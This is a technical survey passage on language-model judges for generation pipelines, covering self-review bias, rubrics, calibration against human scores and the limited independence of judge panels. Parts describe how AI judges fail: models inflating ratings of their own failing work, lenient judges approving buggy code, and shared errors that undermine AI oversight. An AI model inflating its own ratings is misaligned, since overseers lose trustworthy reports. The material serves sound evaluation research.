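The simplest judge is the generator itself, reviewing its own work in the same conversation. In 2023 Madaan and colleagues proposed Self-Refine, in which one model drafts, criticises and revises within a single session. The same year, Huang and colleagues found that models rarely correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. They also found that trying to do so can make the answers worse, as Song (2026) notes in *Cross-Context Review*.

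Later work traced part of the problem to where the text appears in the conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same wrong answer in two places, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. If a model goes on to reach the right answer in a share *P*<sub>user</sub> of the first cases and *P*<sub>own</sub> of the second, its blind spot is

1 − *P*<sub>own</sub> / *P*<sub>user</sub>

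Across 14 open models not specially trained to reason, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, so the models recovered only about a third as often when the error seemed to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the gap, so the models already had the knowledge to fix most of these mistakes. However, the models had not made these errors themselves. When Tsui presented models' real mistakes as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

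*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on code. Models wrote patches for real software issues and rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. The AUROC, which is the probability that a working patch receives a higher rating than a failing one, was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Most of the inflation was in the ratings of failing patches, where it does the most harm. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch did not by itself cause the bias, so the builder needs to start a new conversation but doesn't need to hide who wrote the draft.

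Khullar and colleagues also found the bias much weaker when models rated other models' work. Testing a self-reviewing generator on other models' samples will therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own. The test should use drafts from the pipeline's own generator and arrange the calls as the pipeline will. Even then, a new call to the same model may miss the same errors the generator missed.

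### What the judge sees

Song tested how much of the production history a reviewer should see. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 30 short works (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, and the same model then reviewed them under four conditions. Precision is the share of reported faults that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors the reviewer found, and F1 combines the two.

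| What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, the work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, the work and the original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a new session did significantly better than a second review in the original session (*p* = 0.004), but its lead over a single review in the original session was not significant (*p* = 0.26). Song first reported that lead as significant, but then excluded one set of review records after finding that most of its text also appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Every kind of reviewer missed more than 70% of the planted errors. The precision figures may be too low, since a real fault that nobody planted counts as a false alarm.

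Including the original prompt did not help in this experiment, but a judge in a pipeline usually needs a statement of what the draft was supposed to do. It cannot detect contradictions without the canon or missing features without the specification. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic staff members (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), describes a pipeline that regularly reinserts the original specification into the sessions of both generator and judge. A sensible input for the judge is the draft, the rubric and the requirements, without the generator's reasoning, which mostly consists of arguments for the choices the judge is supposed to assess.

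### One score or several

Separate scores for separate criteria narrow the search for a fault, but they contain less independent information than their number suggests. In *WebNovelBench* (2026), Lin, Zheng and Wang had a language model score chapters from 4,000 Chinese web novels on eight criteria, including sensory detail, distinctive dialogue and smooth changes of scene. They standardised the scores on each criterion, giving values *z*₁ to *z*₈, and looked for the one weighted sum

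*s* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₈*z*₈

that captured as much of the variation as possible. It captured 75.6%.

Lin and colleagues interpret this sum as overall narrative quality. It could also reflect a halo effect, in which the judge's general impression of a chapter influences all eight scores. A builder can test for this by deliberately damaging one quality, for instance by rewriting a chapter so that every character speaks the same way. If the scores for plot and setting fall along with the score for dialogue, the judge is not separating the criteria, and averaging the scores will do little to reduce the judge's error.

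### Absolute scores or comparisons

A judge can also compare two drafts and name the better one. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) notes that comparisons are often more stable than scores but cost more. Comparing every pair among 24 chapters takes 276 calls, while scoring each chapter once takes 24. Earlier studies found that reordering the candidates could change a judge's ranking, so the pipeline should show each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. When the two orders produce different winners, the pipeline can record a tie.

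A judge's comparisons can agree well with human preferences. *Fabula* (2026) describes a writing assistant whose judge uses 63 one-sentence guidelines drawn from textbooks on fiction and a test of creative writing. On pairs of generated screenplays, the correlation between the judge's preferences and people's was 0.72 at first and 0.83 after improvements. Such a judge can choose between drafts. It can also act as a gate if it compares each draft with a fixed reference text that people consider just good enough.

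### Yes/no checklists

A checklist replaces the score with a series of questions that the judge answers yes or no. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, define the result as the share of questions answered yes, or, if question *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, as

Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a chapter's checklist has five questions with weights of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and the chapter fails only the second. Its unweighted score is 80% and its weighted score is 73%. Each "no" also tells the generator what to fix.

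A model can derive the questions from an expert's list of qualities, from readers' comments on earlier drafts, or from the differences between a strong draft and a weak one. Readers' comments seem especially valuable for fiction because they record what bothered people.

Zhou and Tan tested checklists on 100 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. With one method of writing the questions, the preferred answer scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. With another method, the counts were 70, 16 and 14. Short checklists are prone to ties because they allow only a few possible scores. On 100 news summaries, checklist scores correlated strongly with expert ratings. These texts are much shorter than a chapter. Zhou and Tan also cite a study by Furuhashi and colleagues that found checklists useful only some of the time.

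### Scored examples

A rubric that reserves 8 for "strong prose" leaves the judge to decide how strong the prose must be. Examples with scores and reasons make the scale more definite. Anthropic's harness gave its judge several examples with a detailed breakdown of each score, which brought the judge closer to the developer's taste and reduced the drift in scores from round to round. Prabaker and Wilson add that the examples should cover what to mark down as well as what to reward. The preferences of whoever writes the examples affect every later verdict, so the builder should choose them as carefully as the criteria. The builder must also keep the examples out of the set used to test the judge, or the test will measure how well the judge copies them.

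### Anthropic's harness

Rajasekaran, who built Anthropic's harness, combined most of these choices with another: the judge could use the program it was assessing. The work began with web-page design, where Claude's habit of praising its own mediocre output was most obvious. The judge scored each page on four criteria:

- Design quality: whether colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
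- Originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices instead of templates and library defaults. Purple gradients over white cards, a common sign of AI generation, counted as a failure.
- Craft: whether spacing, contrast and typography are technically sound.
- Functionality: whether users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

Design quality and originality had more weight, because Claude already did well on the other two.

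In each round the judge opened the live page through Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a web browser. It navigated the page, took screenshots, scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined its design or started again in a different style. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. For a Dutch art museum, the generator had produced a polished but predictable dark landing page by the ninth round. In the tenth it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional gallery with pictures on the walls and doorways between rooms.

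The generator also had the criteria. Even its first versions, made before the judge gave any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria, so the feedback doesn't explain all of the improvement. The rubric's wording also had side effects, because every phrase in a rubric acts as an instruction to a generator that can read it. A remark that the best designs are "museum quality" made the pages look more alike.

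For complete applications, Rajasekaran divided the work into sprints, each covering one part of the program. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the judge criticized the proposal until the two agreed on what counted as finished. The agreement for one sprint, which covered the level editor of a program for making video games, had 27 criteria. The judge then tested the running program against the criteria and reported every deviation. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the judge found a fault in the order of the server's routes that the unit tests had missed, and a logic error that affected the delete key.

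The early judges were poor testers. They found real bugs but rated them as minor and approved the work. They also tried only the obvious actions, so they missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read their logs, looked for verdicts that a person would have disputed, and changed the judges' instructions accordingly. After several rounds, the grading was reasonable, though the judge still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. Prabaker and Wilson think it is much easier to make a separate judge demanding than to make a generator critical of its own work.

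The game maker shows why running the program matters. A single agent without the harness produced an application that looked finished, but its characters did not respond to the keyboard in play mode. The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although the character sank into platforms and a high wall blocked the way. The harness run also cost more than 20 times as much; Prabaker and Wilson put it at about six hours and $200. There was only one run of each kind, and the harness also had a planner and a far larger budget, so the comparison cannot show how much the judge contributed.

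Rajasekaran got more informative evidence by removing parts of the harness one at a time, after Anthropic had replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.6. The new model could work without sprints, and the judge now assessed the program after the build instead of after every sprint. The judge had become unnecessary on tasks that the generator already handled reliably, but it still found important gaps in harder work, such as the browser-based music program, which took about four hours and cost $124. Newer generators can probably handle more tasks without a judge. A builder who changes generators should therefore run some typical tasks with and without the judge, and ask people which results are better.

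The music program also showed that the judge was limited by what it could perceive. Claude could set the tempo, write a melody and build a drum track, but it could not hear the result. People who listened thought the program was well made but the music was poor.

### Measuring agreement with people

To test a judge, the builder collects drafts of varied quality, asks people to score them, and compares their scores with the judge's. For *N* drafts, let *yᵢ* be the human score of draft *i* and *ŷᵢ* the judge's score. Exact agreement is the share of drafts for which the two are equal. The mean absolute error is

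MAE = (1/*N*) Σ |*ŷᵢ* − *yᵢ*|

Rank correlation depends only on order. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *dᵢ*² / (*N*(*N*² − 1))

where *dᵢ* is the difference between a draft's rank in the two lists. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

Suppose people give five chapters 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and three judges score the same chapters.

| Judge's scores | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
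|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 20% | 1.2 | undefined |
| 5, 4, 6, 8, 7 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Subtracting two points from every score would make the first judge perfect. The second judge is useless, yet it does better than the first on exact agreement and mean absolute error. This is how the empty rubric in Wahi's prototype won its comparison. A builder should therefore calculate all three measures and the average of *ŷᵢ* − *yᵢ*, which shows whether the judge scores too high or too low.

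Disagreement among human readers limits how closely any judge can match them. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a study of memory systems for long stories, compared an automatic judge with human readers on 15 complete stories. The rank correlation was 0.55 overall and 0.38 for style and creativity, and the judge's scores were on average 5.7 points too high out of 100. The readers' own scores differed from one another by an average of 7.5 points for plot and 9 for style and creativity, so a judge shouldn't be expected to match one reader much more closely than that. With only 15 stories, a correlation of 0.55 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.8.

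A high correlation between a judge and human readers may not show how well the judge scores single chapters. Lin and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.93, but this was for rankings of language models. They used three groups of five models, and the readers' score for each model was an average over chapters based on six novels. The judge and the readers ranked one group identically, and in each of the other two they differed only in the order of one pair of neighbouring models. Averaging cancels much of the error in individual scores, so a builder whose pipeline accepts or rejects single chapters needs the correlation for single chapters.

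### Six attempts to calibrate a judge

Wahi reports six rounds of adjusting a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. The test set had 54 code directories with reference scores. The first round measured the original rubric, and each later round made one change to the prompt.

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
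| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for subscriptions left open in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve agreement. The sixth round kept the rubric unchanged but had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. This is probably because a language model produces text in sequence, so its reasons can influence the score only if they come first. Reasons written afterward can only justify a score already given.

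The improvement is smaller than it looks in percentages. In round 6 the judge matched the reference on 28 directories, compared with 23 in round 5 and 25 at the start. Each round was run only once, but Wahi found that repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by no more than one case, so the gain is probably real. Still, a net gain of three directories over the original rubric is weak evidence for a general rule. Lin and colleagues made the opposite choice and had their judge score without explicit reasoning, arguing that this reduces other biases. The order is easy to change, and a builder can test both on the same labelled drafts.

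A language model also produced most of the reference scores. Senior engineers scored 15 of the directories and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. For those 39 directories, "agreement" therefore means agreement between two language models.

In an earlier test on 15 directories that Wahi used for tuning, the judge agreed with human scores 80% of the time, but the same prompt reached only 51.9% agreement on all 54. If those were the 15 that the engineers had scored, the judge matched 12 of them and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the prompt was fitted too closely to the subset. The change from human to model-made labels could also explain some of the drop. In either case, a builder should keep some human-labelled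 drafts out of the prompt-writing process and check the judge against them only at the end.

### Leniency and misordered severity

Agreement figures don't show which mistakes a judge makes. Wahi's judge tended to reward code that looked professional and overlook what would happen when it ran. One server program allocated memory in a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash under load. The judge praised its conventional style and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while the human expert gave it 1. An interface component kept opening event subscriptions without closing them. The judge gave it 4 overall, while the expert gave it 2.

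In a third case, a library contained working passwords in its source code and discarded every error without reporting it. The judge gave it a 4 and described the error handling as defensive. The judge had found the relevant code but drawn the wrong conclusion, so an instruction to look more carefully would not have helped. Rounds 3 and 5 added score limits for the kinds of fault in the first two cases, but overall agreement did not improve.

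The judge also made errors about which fault matters most. In a compliance review, a contract clause had an illegal initial term of 36 months with automatic renewal, and also a stray semicolon. The system under test correctly identified the term and renewal as the main violation, but the judge failed it for not mentioning the semicolon. In another case, the system and the human reviewer both rejected a clause but explained the problem differently, and the judge marked the system's reasoning wrong because an expected phrase was missing.

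A judge, like a mechanical check, needs difficult samples in its test set: polished drafts with one serious fault, rough drafts with only trivial faults, and good drafts that solve the problem in an unexpected way. In fiction, the first kind might be an elegant chapter in which the detective learns the murderer's name two chapters too early.

### Judging a whole book

Yang and Jin's study is the largest test of judges on full novels. They collected 600 recent books averaging 121,000 tokens, with ratings from Goodreads, a website for readers' reviews, and used 150 of the books for testing. They compared four ways of reading:

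- In one pass, the judge reads the entire book and scores it.
- With chapter averages, it scores each chapter, with a summary of the earlier ones to hand, and the program averages the results.
- With running updates, it revises its opinion of the book after every chapter.
- With a summary, it reads an account of the plot and characters plus some excerpts.

They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of books that the judge puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. If there are no ties, the share in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. The results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were as follows.

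| Reading method | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.055 | 53% |
| Chapter averages | 0.152 | 58% |
| Running updates | 0.109 | 55% |
| Summary | 0.134 | 57% |

Guessing would give 50%. A small model that Yang and Jin trained on readers' reviews did better, at about 64%. They could test one-pass reading only on books that fit into the model's input, and it tended to produce criticism that would suit almost any novel. Current models handle long texts much better, so this ranking of methods may no longer hold. The ratings are also hard to predict, because published novels differ less in quality than a pipeline's drafts do, and a book's rating depends partly on who chose to read it. Even so, these figures give little reason to trust a single overall score for a novel.

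Summaries save computation because the pipeline can reuse each one for many verdicts, but they omit much of the prose. GPT-4o's scores for writing quality correlated with ratings at τ = 0.102 when based on the chapters and only 0.045 when based on summaries with excerpts.

Chapter scores can miss problems that span chapters. A chapter can be good on its own and still repeat the emotional turn of the previous three, or set up something that the ending never resolves. Averaging the scores can also hide a decline. If the first 15 chapters score 8 and the last 5 score 5, the mean is still 7.25. Such a decline is realistic, since Wang, Gao and colleagues, in *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark*, found in a human evaluation that fiction by language models tends to start well and end badly.

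High chapter scores may also reflect how well a chapter fits the rubric more than how good the story is. Lin and colleagues' judge placed the best models' chapters around the 99th percentile of popular web novels. But the models were given the eight criteria in their instructions, and the human novelists were not. Two of the criteria also reward the quantity of rhetorical devices and sensory description, which a model can increase without telling a better story.

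*AutoFiction*, a University of Maryland project, drafts a novel's chapters in parallel and reviews each one. It then reviews the full book, audits it across chapters, and uses the combined findings to revise the text. The audit uses text-search tools to count recurring phrases and check facts throughout the manuscript, so it doesn't rely on the model's memory of a long text. In the recommended setup, Claude Opus 4.6 drafts the chapters and GPT-5.4 reviews them. Claude also does the full-book review and the audit, because it found more real problems at those stages than GPT-5.4 did in the developers' tests. An 18-chapter novel with two review-and-revision cycles takes about 200 agent jobs and costs roughly $120 to $250.

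*AutoFiction* reports that people who read the project's 41 books found interesting descriptions and ideas in them, but that the novels often failed in long-range coherence and prose quality, with repeated concepts, distracting details and weak dialogue. The pipeline's reviews look for several of these faults, including redundancy between chapters and flat dialogue. Many of the books came from earlier versions of the pipeline that lacked some of the current stages, so the faults don't prove that the reviews failed. A fairer test would ask readers to compare the same manuscript before and after the full-book review, without telling them which version is which.

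## Why several judges make the same mistakes

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several judges and take a majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet made the argument for this in 1785, for questions with one right answer. Suppose each voter is right with the same probability, greater than one half, and the voters err independently. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards certainty as the group grows. If three independent judges each assess 80% of drafts correctly, their majority verdict will be right on 89.6% of them. With nine such judges, the figure is 98%.

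The theorem also implies that if each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority worse. A judge that is right about 80% of all drafts may still be wrong about most drafts of one kind, such as polished chapters with a single serious fault. On those chapters, a panel of similar judges will be wrong more often than one judge would.

The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. It requires that one judge's error on a draft not change the probability that another judge is also wrong about it. Language models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so a draft that misleads one often misleads the others.

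### From correlation to effective votes

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the error rates of two judges. The correlation of their errors is

*r* = (*P*(both wrong) − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two judges each misjudge 20% of drafts. If their errors were independent, both would misjudge the same 4% of drafts, and *r* would be 0. If both misjudge the same 12%, *r* is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.5. If they misjudge exactly the same drafts, *r* is 1.

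The number of *effective votes* is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the correlated panel. To derive it, suppose that *k* judges have errors with the same variance σ², and that every pair has the same correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of *k* variances, each σ², and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, each *r*σ². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of their average error:

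σ² (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

For *m* independent judges, the variance of the average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

When the correlation differs between pairs of judges, *r* is the mean correlation. Nine judges with *r* = 0.391 have 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. As the number of judges *k* grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/*r*, about 2.6 here. A hundred judges with this correlation would have 2.52 effective votes.

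The formula comes from survey sampling. Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to calculate how much information a survey loses when its respondents resemble one another. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) similarly found that a set of dependent sources estimating an unknown quantity is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low."

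Effective votes do not measure a bias that all the judges share. If every judge scores drafts two points too high, the panel's average is also two points too high, however many judges it has. The correlation doesn't reveal this bias because its formula subtracts each judge's average error.

### Nine models from seven families

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these quantities for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main task was natural language inference. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, each labeled by 100 people, and counted the most common label as correct.

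Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would be if its members erred independently. He calculated how often each judge confused one label with another on easy, medium and hard items, then used those rates to simulate each judge's votes separately. The simulation therefore allows for items that are hard for every judge. The last row of the table comes from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two answers.

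| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge roughly matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. Kohli picked that judge using the same items that measured its accuracy, which slightly overstates its accuracy. But with 1,000 items the standard error is only about one percentage point, so luck is unlikely to explain a lead of 6.5 points on SNLI. A builder needs labelled items to identify the best judge, and one who has them may gain more from finding that judge than from adding others.

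Unanimous verdicts were also wrong more often than they would have been if the judges had erred independently. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 99.98%. There were 51 items that all nine got wrong, when independence would predict fewer than one. Accuracy fell to 63.1% on items where at least one judge dissented, so a split vote is still a good reason to look at a draft again, even though a unanimous vote doesn't prove that a draft is sound.

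Other ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, and a method that weights judges by their accuracy on labelled items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy on any dataset. Weights based on the correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI. On MNLI, removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases.

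Changing the prompt didn't help much either. Rewording it, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the output left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. The single judge that Wahi tested did better when it wrote its reasons before the score, but in a panel this may make the judges' errors more alike.

Some of the panel's "errors" on MNLI are defensible readings. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35.3% of the human labellers had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of the labellers agreed.

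Adding many more models makes little difference. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three datasets and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The panel reproduced the full spread of human opinion as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, so its value depends partly on what the builder wants from it. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two strong but redundant members with less accurate models made the errors more diverse and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

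### Panels that beat their members

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a panel to check product data at Amazon. Each judge read a product description and decided whether a stated attribute, such as "color: silver", was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. The panel combined seven models with three prompts each, for a total of 21 judges. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The mean correlation was 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between models from different families.

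The panel was right on 95.2% of the 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration. These figures somewhat favour the panel, because the reference labels partly depended on its votes. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label assigned during data generation without human review if the panel's majority agreed with it, as it did for 88.9% of products. An expert later checked 400 of these and disagreed with 12, so the effect is probably small. The expert disagreed with none of the 100 unanimous verdicts in the sample, a much better result than Kohli's. Whether a product description mentions silver is more clear-cut than whether one sentence implies another, so unanimous verdicts are probably more reliable on tasks with clear answers.

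The same data show that a builder gains more from varying the model family than from varying the prompt. Three families with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy on average, while one family with three prompts reached 89.9%. The formula predicts the direction of this difference, since the three judges from different families have a correlation of 0.34 and 1.79 effective votes, while the three from one family have a correlation of 0.53 and 1.46 effective votes.

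The best-known evidence for panels is an older paper, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). It compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The panel agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on all three datasets, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. On Natural Questions, kappa was 0.763 for the panel and 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel also cost about one-seventh as much.

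Kohli says the two results differ because the earlier study compared the panel with the average judge, while his own compared it with the best. A panel easily beats its average member because individual quirks cancel out, but it can dilute the verdicts of its best one. This explanation is only partly right, because Verga and colleagues also report scores for each member, and their panel beat all three on two of the datasets. It beat the best member by only 0.014 and 0.004, however, and on the third dataset Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. GPT-4 was also a weak standard of comparison, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The study therefore shows that a cheap panel can match a good judge, but offers little evidence that it can do much better than its best member.

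### From short labels to long drafts

All of these experiments used short items with a few possible labels. Kohli warns that the correlation may be different for open-ended writing or code review. It could well be lower, because a judge can find fault with many parts of a chapter, and two judges who both reject it may do so for different reasons. Different reasons help the generator repair the chapter even when the votes are redundant, because it can work from both lists of faults.

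The correlation between judges' errors could also be higher. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) included a task closer to scoring drafts, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. A model's error was the difference between its rating and a human's. For two models from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65, which would limit a panel of any size to about 1.5 effective votes. This correlation is probably too high, because an unusual human rating produces the same apparent error in every model.

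The same difficulty affects any measurement on fiction. A builder can't calculate error correlations from the judges' scores alone, because two good judges will agree about a good chapter. The calculation needs human scores, preferably averaged over several readers so that one reader's taste doesn't look like a shared error. Kohli found that the estimate of effective votes stabilized at around 200 to 300 items. Labelling that many chapters would be expensive, and an estimate from 30 will be rough.

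### When the judge shares a model with the generator

A judge's errors can also be correlated with the generator's. If both are the same model, they may share a blind spot, where the misconception that put a fault into the draft also prevents the judge from detecting the fault. *Self-preference* is a different problem, in which a judge scores its own model's work higher than equally good work by another model.

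A judge that approves its own wrong answer may favour that answer because it is its own, or it may simply find the question too hard. To separate these causes, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly wrong answer from another model of comparable ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference. Both problems cause false passes in a pipeline, but they need different remedies. Disguising the style of a draft might reduce self-preference, but it would not help when the judge and the generator share a blind spot.

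*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured a related preference, that of judges for answers from their own model family. Judges from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from all four, but no model judged its own answers. To separate preference from quality, the study compared the support each family's answers received from the same-family judge with the support they received from the other judges. Same-family judges gave 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support. A simpler method, which compared how one judge treated different families, had made the Qwen judge look strongly biased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

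Familiarity seems to account for much of this preference. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. This association doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, and the models are old and small by current standards. If familiarity does cause it, a judge from the generator's family will tend to favour the generator's habitual phrases, which are what a phrase scan looks for.

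Self-preference may vanish when a judge cannot recognise the author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of generated text, so that writing style could not affect the results. Judges that didn't know who had made a selection showed no preference for their own. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Khullar and colleagues, in contrast, found that stating who the author was had little effect on ratings of code in a new conversation. Since the evidence conflicts and the judge doesn't need to know the author's identity, the simplest course is to leave it out of the prompt.

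Two large studies from 2025 show that choosing a different model only partly prevents shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models with nothing obvious in common. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

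Errors that a judge shares with the model it is marking distort its verdicts. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underestimated the accuracy of better models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in judgements of free-text answers (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*). They tested nine judges on answers from 39 models and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to the judge's. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and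 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Both studies measured similarity mainly on multiple-choice questions, and the models they tested are now well out of date. If the trend has continued, switching to another company's judge will protect less against shared mistakes with each generation of models.

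### A four-reader panel made from one model

The following calculation for autonovel's reader panel is an illustration, because nobody has published the panel's error correlations. Suppose one model plays all four readers, with a different prompt for each. If their errors are as correlated as those of the Amazon judges that shared a model, *r* is 0.53 and the panel has

4 / (1 + 3 × 0.53) = 1.54 effective votes

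Four readers from different model families, with *r* = 0.34, would have 1.98 effective votes. The estimate of 1.54 could be too low if the personas make the readers differ more than three wordings of the same instruction do. It could also be too high, because all four readers in the independent port of autonovel receive the same plot summary and none can detect a fault that the summary leaves out. If this raised *r* to 0.8, the panel would have 1.18 effective votes.

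Such a panel can still be useful for suggesting revisions, since an editor persona and a genre-reader persona may comment on different things. But the calculation applies to their votes, so if all four vote that the middle of the book works, a pipeline should count this as roughly one and a half favourable opinions.

### What makes errors more independent

Judges from other families help, but only if they are accurate enough. Suppose a draft passes only when two judges both approve it, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ now be their false-pass rates. Rearranging the formula for correlation gives the share of bad drafts that get through:

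*P*(both pass) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two judges from one family each pass 15% of bad drafts and *r* is 0.36, both will pass 6.8% of them. Replacing the second with an equally accurate judge from another family, with *r* = 0.26, lowers this to 5.6%. But if the replacement passes 25% of bad drafts, both judges will pass 7.8%, more than the original pair.

The two correlations in this example come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested how often pairs of models accepted the same false claim. It used 15 open models from five families and took the verdicts from simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the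 correlation also fell, but shared false acceptances rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a builder should test candidate pairs on labelled drafts instead of choosing them by brand.

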